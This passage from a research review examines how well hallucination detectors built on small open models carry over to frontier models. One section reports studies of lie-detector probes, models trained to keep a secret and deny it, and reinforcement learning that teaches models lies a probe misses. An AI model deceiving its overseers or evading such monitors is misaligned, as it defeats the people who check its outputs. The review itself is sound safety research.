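The two small surrogates add 0.011 and 0.020, and without uncertainty ranges it is hard to tell whether gains that small are real. The large gain, 0.054, comes from a surrogate ten times the size of the model it judges. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gives no weight to the smaller model's own probe. Using a large model to judge a smaller one is the reverse of using a small open model to check a frontier model. Every surrogate in the study's main experiment was also larger than the model it judged.

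Nobody outside the developer can compute $s_M$ for a closed model, so the relevant column is the one for the surrogate's probe alone. The results in that column are more encouraging, with a surrogate less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B scoring within about 0.012 of that model's own probe. But this result covers only one model and one dataset, and the size gap between an open 3-billion-parameter model and a frontier model is far wider than the gap tested here.

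### Borrowing another model's confidence

The idea of using an open model to judge a closed one dates from when GPT-4 and Claude gave users no token probabilities. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) paired a closed model's answers with confidence scores from Llama 2 70B on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 answered each question itself, without seeing the closed model's answer, and the probability of its own choice served as the confidence score for the closed model's answer.

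The headline result is a rise in "AUC" from 0.805 to 0.821 for GPT-4, but this isn't AUROC. It is the accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of questions answered, so random confidence would already score 0.735, GPT-4's accuracy. The AUROCs show a smaller benefit for the more accurate models:

| Judged model | Accuracy | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence |
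|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Claude 1.3 | 66% | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 0.646 | 0.657 |

Llama 2 itself got about 59% of the questions right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.738 on its own answers. The AUROC drops as the judged model's accuracy rises above Llama 2's. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a drop would be expected if the surrogate's confidence mainly measures how hard a question is. Questions that are hard for Llama 2 are also hard for GPT-3.5, but some of them are easy for GPT-4. Shrivastava and colleagues also attribute the method's performance to the same questions being hard for both models. GPT-4's correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with that of the weaker 13-billion-parameter version.

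Llama 2's confidence was more useful as a supplement to GPT-4's. GPT-4's stated confidence was 0.9 on half of the questions, so it could not be used to rank those questions against each other. Using Llama 2's confidence only to break such ties raised the AUROC to 0.692.

Later work shows the surrogate an answer and trains it to judge whether that answer is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 labelled answers from each of eight models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, by 0.265 in AUROC. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a small model can judge a much larger model's answers.

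The comparison is biased towards the small model, because it was trained on labelled answers that included Llama3-70B's, while the large model's confidence was used without adjustment. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge their own and each other's answers, Qwen judged both sets better. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it scored 83.5% on the exam, against 78.3% for Llama). Once a surrogate sees the answer, knowing the subject seems to matter more than having written the text. This would put small surrogates at a disadvantage, since they tend to know less.

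The surrogate's training data may also not include answers from the frontier model. The trained Qwen3-8B did well on one model missing from its training data, Qwen3-32B. Its ECE on that model's answers was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. However, this result only measures calibration, and the two models are closely related.

### Reading long answers from larger models

Obeso and colleagues tested surrogates on long factual replies. They trained a LoRA probe in each of five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on that model's own replies. Each probe then scored replies by the other four models. A probe's AUROC on another model's replies was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's replies, so most of what these probes detect doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply. Surrogates therefore look practical, although every reply has to be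 run through a second model.

Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model writes true things that a smaller surrogate doesn't know enough to confirm, which would cause false alarms. The larger models' mistakes may also be more plausible, which would cause missed errors. AUROC can't distinguish these explanations, but results at a fixed cutoff could, by showing whether the probe flags more correct details or fewer invented ones. Xiao and colleagues' trained surrogate also did worse on the larger model's answers, scoring 0.865 on Gemma3-27B and 0.890 on Llama-3.1-8B.

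Probes in larger models also did better on text from every model, though part of that advantage may come from the LoRA adapters, which have more trainable parameters in a larger model. Using a small model to judge a larger model's answers combines two disadvantages, a small surrogate and text from a large model.

### Applying a detector to another model's probabilities

Some closed models return the probabilities of their most likely tokens. A team can then train a detector on a small model's probabilities and apply it directly to the larger model's, without running the text through a surrogate model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with 3, 8 and 12 billion parameters.

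The GURI detector receives the ten most likely tokens at each step, their probabilities, and a vector that identifies each token, built from fixed random numbers. Without the vectors, a detector can't distinguish an even split between "big" and "huge" from one between "big" and "small", though only the second matters much. Because the vectors depend only on each token's text, they work across models with different vocabularies.

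When Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on one model and tested it on another's answers to the same kind of question, it beat the second model's token-probability confidence in 17 of 18 cases. LOS-Net, an earlier detector that sees only the probabilities, managed this in 7. The move from the smallest model to the largest is the most relevant one here:

| Questions | Gemma-4-12B's confidence | GURI trained on Llama-3.2-3B | GURI trained on Gemma-4-12B |
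|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.611 | 0.749 | 0.848 |
| TriviaQA | 0.673 | 0.734 | 0.827 |
| Natural Questions | 0.553 | 0.674 | 0.790 |

The transferred detector is clearly better than plain confidence, which is a weak baseline here, but it scores 0.09 to 0.12 lower than one trained on the larger model. Conditions were also favourable, since only the model changed. When the dataset changed too, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, GURI averaged 0.621 and plain confidence 0.623. Transfers to or from Natural Questions, where the prompt included a source passage, were close to guessing. A detector built for a small model on benchmark questions and then used on real traffic to a frontier model would face both changes.

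The labels add some doubt because the software counted an answer as right if the reference text appeared anywhere in 100 tokens of output, even in text the model produced after its answer should have ended. Goldshtein and colleagues also tested GURI on GPT-4.1, but they trained it on GPT-4.1's own answers, so that result isn't evidence of transfer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A surrogate can't be expected to flag a misconception it shares with the writing model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models and mostly harder questions with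 ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

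Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$. If they agree on 76% of questions, $\kappa$ is $(0.76 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.5$. Among 130 models, $\kappa$ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

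Goel and colleagues also had models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). For all nine models that did the marking, similarity to the model being marked still predicted the marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

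*Too Consistent to Detect* reports a much lower figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If the two models make similar numbers of self-consistent errors, Qwen must share a similarly low percentage of Llama's.

The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. For example, if the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it shares 24% of the first model's errors. If it repeats the same wrong answer in every sample for 40% of these shared errors, the overlap by the stricter test is 9.6%. I chose both 40% figures to make the numbers match, so the example shows only that both results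 can be true. Multiple-choice questions also offer a few tempting wrong options, which probably makes agreement more likely than in free text.

So the low overlap is a good reason to try a second model, but it understates how often the surrogate leans towards the same wrong answer. It also doesn't show that the surrogate has learned the right one. For a small surrogate, lack of knowledge may be the bigger problem. Suppose a frontier model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and a surrogate that gets 750 right flags every answer that differs from its own:

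| Frontier model's answers | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees and flags |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right | 740 | 210 |
| 50 wrong | 24 | 26 |

This assumes that the surrogate gets 10 of the 50 missed questions right and repeats the frontier model's mistake on 60% of the other 40. The surrogate misses 24 errors because it makes the same mistakes, and its own mistakes cause 210 false alarms, so only 11% of its flags are correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues observed this bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This method underrated models that were more accurate than the reference model and overrated less accurate ones.

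A trained probe should do better than this crude comparison, since it can learn to give a middling score when the surrogate has little relevant knowledge. A stronger surrogate has more knowledge to check an answer against, but it is also more likely to share a frontier model's misconceptions. In the experiments so far, the extra knowledge has mattered more than having independent mistakes.

### What only the writing model's hidden states reveal

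A surrogate's score indicates whether a text looks false to the surrogate. The writing model's hidden states could contain something else, such as a sign that it failed to recall a fact and made one up. If a model invents the birth date of an obscure chemist, a surrogate that wasn't trained on any text about the chemist has little information for judging the date. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, recommend reporting surrogate results separately, because the surrogate replaces the signal that the detector was meant to measure.

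Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes it hard to measure how much the replacement loses. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on a different model's hidden states usually worked about as well as probes trained on the model's own. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe trained on a different model's hidden states could do well by predicting whether that different model would succeed.

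Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, and the advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. There was no advantage in mathematics. The 5% figure is probably too high, because the two models' results are always opposite on these questions, so any signal of success in the other model's hidden states predicts failure for the model being judged. But a plausible explanation for the effect is that each model has memorised different facts, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

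This may explain why Xiao and colleagues found no benefit from having a model judge itself, since they compared models on whole test sets. Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when two models were trained on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. Neither experiment measured error detection.

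A frontier model has learned many facts that a small surrogate hasn't, so questions that only one of them answers correctly should be much more common than they are between two models of similar size. Access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer seems to help most on those questions. Most of the evidence comes from tests between similar models, so it probably overstates how well a small surrogate would judge a frontier model's answers.

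## What has been measured on the largest models

Because outsiders can't see inside closed models, published tests of probes come almost entirely from open ones, and in hallucination research these have mostly had 70 billion parameters or fewer. Signals that need only text or token probabilities have reached further:

| Signal | Open models, up to at least | Closed models include |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | 72 billion parameters | no outside access |
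| Agreement among samples | 72 billion | GPT-4o |
| Token probabilities | 671 billion | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Stated confidence | 671 billion | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 |

The 671-billion-parameter results come from Tao and colleagues' multiple-choice exam, so they show little about answers in free text. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tests GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics problems, short factual questions, code and long answers. It uses both token-probability scores and agreement among samples. The token-probability tests were possible only because OpenAI's interface returned those probabilities, and a developer can choose not to provide them.

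Hallucination probes have still mostly been tested on models with no more than about 70 billion parameters. That was the largest size tested by Lee and colleagues and by Obeso and colleagues. *PARALLAX* (2026), which compares six new detection methods with fourteen existing ones, uses Llama-3.3-70B. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, predicted with well above chance accuracy which multiple-choice option the model would pick, before it had written any reasoning. That is a different task from predicting whether the answer is wrong.

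The older evidence is also further from the frontier than parameter counts suggest. Probe results from Llama-3.3-70B, for example, come from a model that is large but no longer very capable. It scored 14 in mid-2026 on a general capability index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model with about a seventeenth of the parameters, scored 27, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 scored 54. The index mostly measures reasoning and practical tasks, so Llama-3.3-70B may still have better factual recall than Qwen3.5-4B.

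### Lie detectors on models of up to a trillion parameters

The index scores above come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It is the closest thing to a probe study at frontier scale, though it is about lying. All three researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

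They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that hallucinates usually has no such belief. Suppose a model cites a paper that doesn't exist. The citation is a lie if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the paper up on purpose. It is an honest error if the model produced a plausible title because it couldn't recall a real one, although the text may be identical. A lie detector can look for a conflict between what the model has learned and what it writes, but an honest error may involve no such conflict.

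To make lies, Cooney and colleagues gave each model trivia questions with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that induced it to lie or to be honest. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. That filter removes the cases that matter most for hallucination, where the model would have got the answer wrong anyway. They then compared these detectors:

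- The judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including any written reasoning, and rates how likely a lie is.
- The Apollo probe reads hidden states across the reply, after training on factual statements paired with prompts to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes or no when someone asks whether it just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the topic, and looks for a pattern in the token probabilities of the answers.

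The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Sorting the models by capability and averaging the published scores gives a better sense of how much better:

| Detector | 10 least capable | Middle 10 | 11 most capable |
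|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Apollo probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

(The last row leaves out three models in the middle group, because the classifier needs replies without reasoning and those models can't switch it off.)

The two probes improve modestly, and the classifier based on token probabilities stops improving after the middle group. Part of the judge's gain comes from having more reasoning to read, not from the models' size or general ability. Its three lowest scores in the table are for Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer.

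The study's horizontal axis is capability, and newer models are more capable at any given size, so this shouldn't be treated as a trend with size. The Apollo probe scored 0.74 on Qwen3-32B and 0.95 on the slightly smaller but newer Qwen3.5-27B. On the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 it scored 0.84, the same as on Llama-3.3-70B, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored only 0.73. A linear probe can therefore work on a model that large, but not especially well.

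Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Cooney and colleagues, found that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. From one model, we can't tell whether the cause was its capability or something particular to how Anthropic trained it.

### Models trained to hide something

Prompted lies may be easier to detect than lies that come from training, so the team also trained secrets into 13 models, all built from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One was trained to tailor its answers to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. The belief that the user is female appears openly in its written reasoning. To check that such models had not just memorised a script, the team gave them new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly, such as translating into French. Their answers reflected the trained belief in 60% to 78% of cases on average, depending on the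 base model.

Median scores fell for every detector that uses hidden states or token probabilities:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge performed best, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because it reads the models' written reasoning. The researchers had discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret belief, to verify that the trained models held it.

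Balanced accuracy overstates how badly the Apollo probe failed. Its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. But the cutoff, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, failed almost entirely. A cutoff is also easy to set wrongly. When Cooney's team repeated the original Apollo experiment, they found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cutoff, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from 96% to 73%.

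Training doesn't fully explain the drop either. When the team instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. They therefore seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or just instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so training is the more likely cause of its later drop. The failure of the other two detectors may be more relevant to hallucination detection, because both had done well across dozens of lie-inducing prompts, all on trivia, but failed when the subject was the model's own behaviour.

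### Probes at 405 billion parameters

The other large study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), used a lie detector to choose which training examples an expert should review. It covered Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion.

The method first trains a linear probe at the middle layer on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. The probe then screens replies for preference training. If it flags a reply, a simulated expert judges it and usually prefers the truth. Otherwise, a simulated cheap labeller judges it and prefers the lie about 73% of the time. These judgments train the reward model, which scores replies in RLHF.

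With the probe's cutoff set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of the finished model's replies that were both deceptive and missed by the probe fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. This share can exceed 1% because reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce lies that the probe misses, so the figures reflect the probe, the reward model and the training together. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary of the work that larger models' probes raised fewer false alarms, which is more direct evidence about detection.

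The false alarms depended heavily on what the probe had learned from. They compared three sets of training data, with the cutoff set to catch 90% of lies:

| Probe trained on | Honest replies flagged, Llama 70B | Honest replies flagged, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

If 5% of replies were lies, about 94% of the Llama probe's flags would be correct in the first row, but only about 25% would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 14%. The difference between the two rows is far larger than any effect the study attributes to model size. A probe trained on text by other models also did badly on the tested model's own replies. At the stricter cutoffs, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an 8-billion-parameter model. Retraining the probe on the model's own replies reduced the problem, which is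 consistent with findings on hallucination probes.

All the Llama models come from one family, so this result separates a trend with size from differences between model generations, at least roughly. It is the largest probe result in either study that does so. However, it concerns lies rather than hallucinations. In the test conversations, the relevant facts appear in the system prompt, so a lie contradicts text that the model has just read. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor reading the conversation could easily spot such lies and would outperform the probe. The most similar hallucination would be a summary that contradicts its source, rather than a misremembered date. The study included no reasoning models.

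In a smaller study, an apparent trend with model size came from narrow training data, which is a reason to be careful with trends of this kind, including unfavourable ones. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the same content was written in a different style, and the drop appeared to be greater for larger models. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, probes on both the 4 and 27 billion parameter models recovered to about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen.

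Kumar also tested whether the probes were only detecting the model's uncertainty. They were not, since removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain changed AUROC by at most 0.004. This makes combining a probe with an uncertainty measure more promising. It also differs from hallucination detection, which often relies on uncertainty.

### How often frontier models hallucinate

A detector's precision depends on how often the model is wrong. Published error rates for frontier models range from about 1% to well over half, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the tests count.

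Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions and allows them to decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its hallucination rate works out at about 69%.

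That last figure follows from the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. The same arithmetic works for other models. The figures for the two older models below come from the launch paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which used an earlier and easier set of questions.

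| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is much lower than Fable 5.1's, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's. The official rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On the earlier version of the test, a model with 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which a model that small could achieve only by almost never guessing.

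The last column is the relevant one for a detector, because a refusal contains nothing to flag. If the example detector again catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, about 72% of its flags would be correct on Fable 5.1's answers but only 38% on Gemini 4 Carbon's. Gemini declines many of the questions it would have got wrong, so it has in effect already used some uncertainty signal. Its remaining errors are presumably those that this signal missed, and an outside detector based on similar information may miss them too.

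Other tests give quite different figures. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and required citations for factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% of cases with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Newer models have since replaced both.

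These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation fails. The software's judgments of whether a source supported the content differed from human annotators' about 12% of the time, while two humans disagreed with each other 7.5% of the time. By contrast, Fan and colleagues cite a rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family without web access on LongFact, which requires long answers on well-documented topics.

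A model's error rate can vary widely even within one benchmark. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world, reports an average of 17% for GPT-5.5 on its hardest settings, but the rate ranged from 0% to 37.5% across the twelve settings. A team therefore has to measure the error rate on its own material to know how many of a detector's flags will be false alarms.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

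The kinds of mistakes a frontier model makes matter as much as how often it makes them. Its hidden states might contain the right answer if it learned the fact but failed to produce it, but they can't if it never learned the fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only models' behaviour to distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall, which let them include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and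 the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight answers to every question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. However, frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without written reasoning, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it.

The gap is partly a product of the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four recall questions correctly. If a model answered each recall question correctly for 92% of facts, and the results were independent, it would recall only $0.92^4 \approx 72\%$ of them. So the 26% to 34% figure doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers are wrong. The leading passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers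 tried to choose facts that couldn't be guessed from the context. Even allowing for both problems, frontier models fail on many facts that they can produce in another context.

The most important result for detection may be that the mix of failure types changes with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common, and at their peak affected 33% of facts even with reasoning. In GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of all failures. A detector validated on a very small model has therefore mostly learned to recognise when a fact isn't stored, while most failures on a frontier model would be failures to recall stored facts. This difference alone could raise or lower the detector's score.

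There is some reason to expect detection to improve for methods that ask a model to check an answer. When models had to write the answer, reversed questions were harder than direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Reversed questions were not harder when models chose the answer from a list. If models can recognise answers they can't produce, they might also spot an error when shown their own wrong answer, which is what P(True) relies on. But choosing from a list is easier than checking an answer in real use, because the list contains the right answer, while a model checking its own mistake sees only the mistake.

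Probes might also benefit, since the network holds the relevant fact somewhere, but the success of lie detectors doesn't establish this. In the prompted-lie experiments, the model could answer the same question correctly under a neutral prompt. A model that fails to recall the fact gets the question wrong even under a neutral prompt, so the correct answer may never become active enough in the hidden states for a probe to read.

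The effect on sampling is harder to predict. A model that can't recall a name might give a different one each time, which semantic entropy would detect, or give the same wrong one each time. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning models gave a higher fraction of right answers per question with reasoning on, and that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't otherwise recall. They don't report whether the remaining wrong answers also became more uniform. Their eight samples per question would be enough for a first test of this, and the samples include answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which are far beyond the models on which most detectors have been validated.

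Some errors in current chatbots change when the same question is asked again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, as well as outdated figures presented as current. Repeating a question could expose the inconsistencies but probably not the outdated figures.

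## What validation on cheap models can and cannot establish

A team that wants to monitor a frontier model will usually develop its detector on a small open model, where errors are common and the hidden states are accessible. The team then risks relying on the cutoff, choice of method and expected number of false alarms from the small model when it has hardly tested any of them on the frontier model.

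### Which sizes researchers use

Thirteen recent papers on detection and uncertainty, chosen as a convenience sample, give a rough picture of current practice. Six of them report detector tests only on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model had 3 billion parameters in *HalluScan*, 12 billion in Kim and colleagues' paper, and 14 billion in *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). It had 8 billion in the other three: *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025), and *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026).

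Five papers tested models as large as 70 to 72 billion parameters: one by Lee and colleagues, *OpenHalDet* by Li and colleagues, *PARALLAX*, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) and *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025). Only two went further. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 as well as open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. None of these models was still at the frontier by late 2026.

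Even a paper that tests large models may base its main claims on smaller ones. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* reports its 70-billion-parameter results only in an appendix on scalability. To support its claim that detection improves on larger models, it cites a rise in AUROC on science questions from 0.820 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.897 on the 14-billion-parameter one. The same method scored 0.750 on Llama-3.1-70B. Some researchers acknowledge such limits. *HalluScan* warns that its findings may not hold at 7 or 70 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues restrict their claims to the five models they tested.

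### What cheap models are good for

Small models allow experiments that nobody outside a large company could run on a frontier model. For example, Hron and colleagues trained models on a database of known facts, and Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with up to four sets of instructions and five sampling settings, for up to 600 combinations per question. Anyone can repeat such an experiment on the same weights years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model. Small models also need less computing. The tests in *PARALLAX* took 4 to 6 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 18 to 24 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

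Cheap models are also useful for ruling out bad methods and benchmarks. *PARALLAX* used a simple text-similarity score that doesn't use a model's internals, and it detected "hallucinations" almost perfectly on several widely used benchmarks because the way they were built revealed the labels. Once the researchers controlled for this, most established detectors performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on hidden states from the upper layers. Because such a flaw is in the dataset, it discredits high scores on that dataset for models of any size.

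A low score on a small model is not enough reason by itself to drop a method. The semantic entropy probe in *OpenHalDet*, for example, ranked low on the smaller Llama model but near the top on the larger one. On the 1.5- to 3-billion-parameter models in *HalluScan*, three methods, including a language model acting as judge, tended to rate hallucinated answers as more reliable than correct ones. This may be peculiar to the answers of very small models. It is safe to drop a method only if the reason it failed also applies to larger models. For example, a dispersion score can't flag an error that a model repeats in every sample, whatever the model's size.

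### Labels and answer length

Even on small models, a detector's good score may reflect how the answers were labelled more than how well it detects hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues examined ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. This penalises long answers, and those over 100 tokens consistently fell below the cutoff whether or not they were correct.

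Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers and found that only 40% of those ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. Labeling errors can still make a poor detector look good, because if long answers are labeled wrong, any score that rises with length will match the labels. Eigenscore, a detector that measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary, had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 on Mistral-7B.

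When Janiak and colleagues replaced the ROUGE-L labels with the judge's, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.873 to 0.669. A score based on average token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.584. (They report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower figure. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.) Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

Length also predicts errors under the better labels. The best of three simple length measures averaged 0.751 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, about 0.02 below semantic entropy on each. Janiak and colleagues conclude that length can rival complex detectors. That is fair for these two models, although a different length measure did best on each. Relying on length is a particular problem for transfer because post-training changes how long a model's answers are. A detector that mostly measures length could stop working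 on a model whose right and wrong answers are equally long.

Ilia and Aziz found that researchers seldom check their labels. Of 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, 61 used software to label answers as correct or incorrect, and only 14 of those compared the software with human judgment. Ilia and Aziz then had people mark answers from four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC. Poor labels hurt the best measures most. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the truly best measure ranked 1.7 on average under accurate automatic labels and 4.4 under poor ones.

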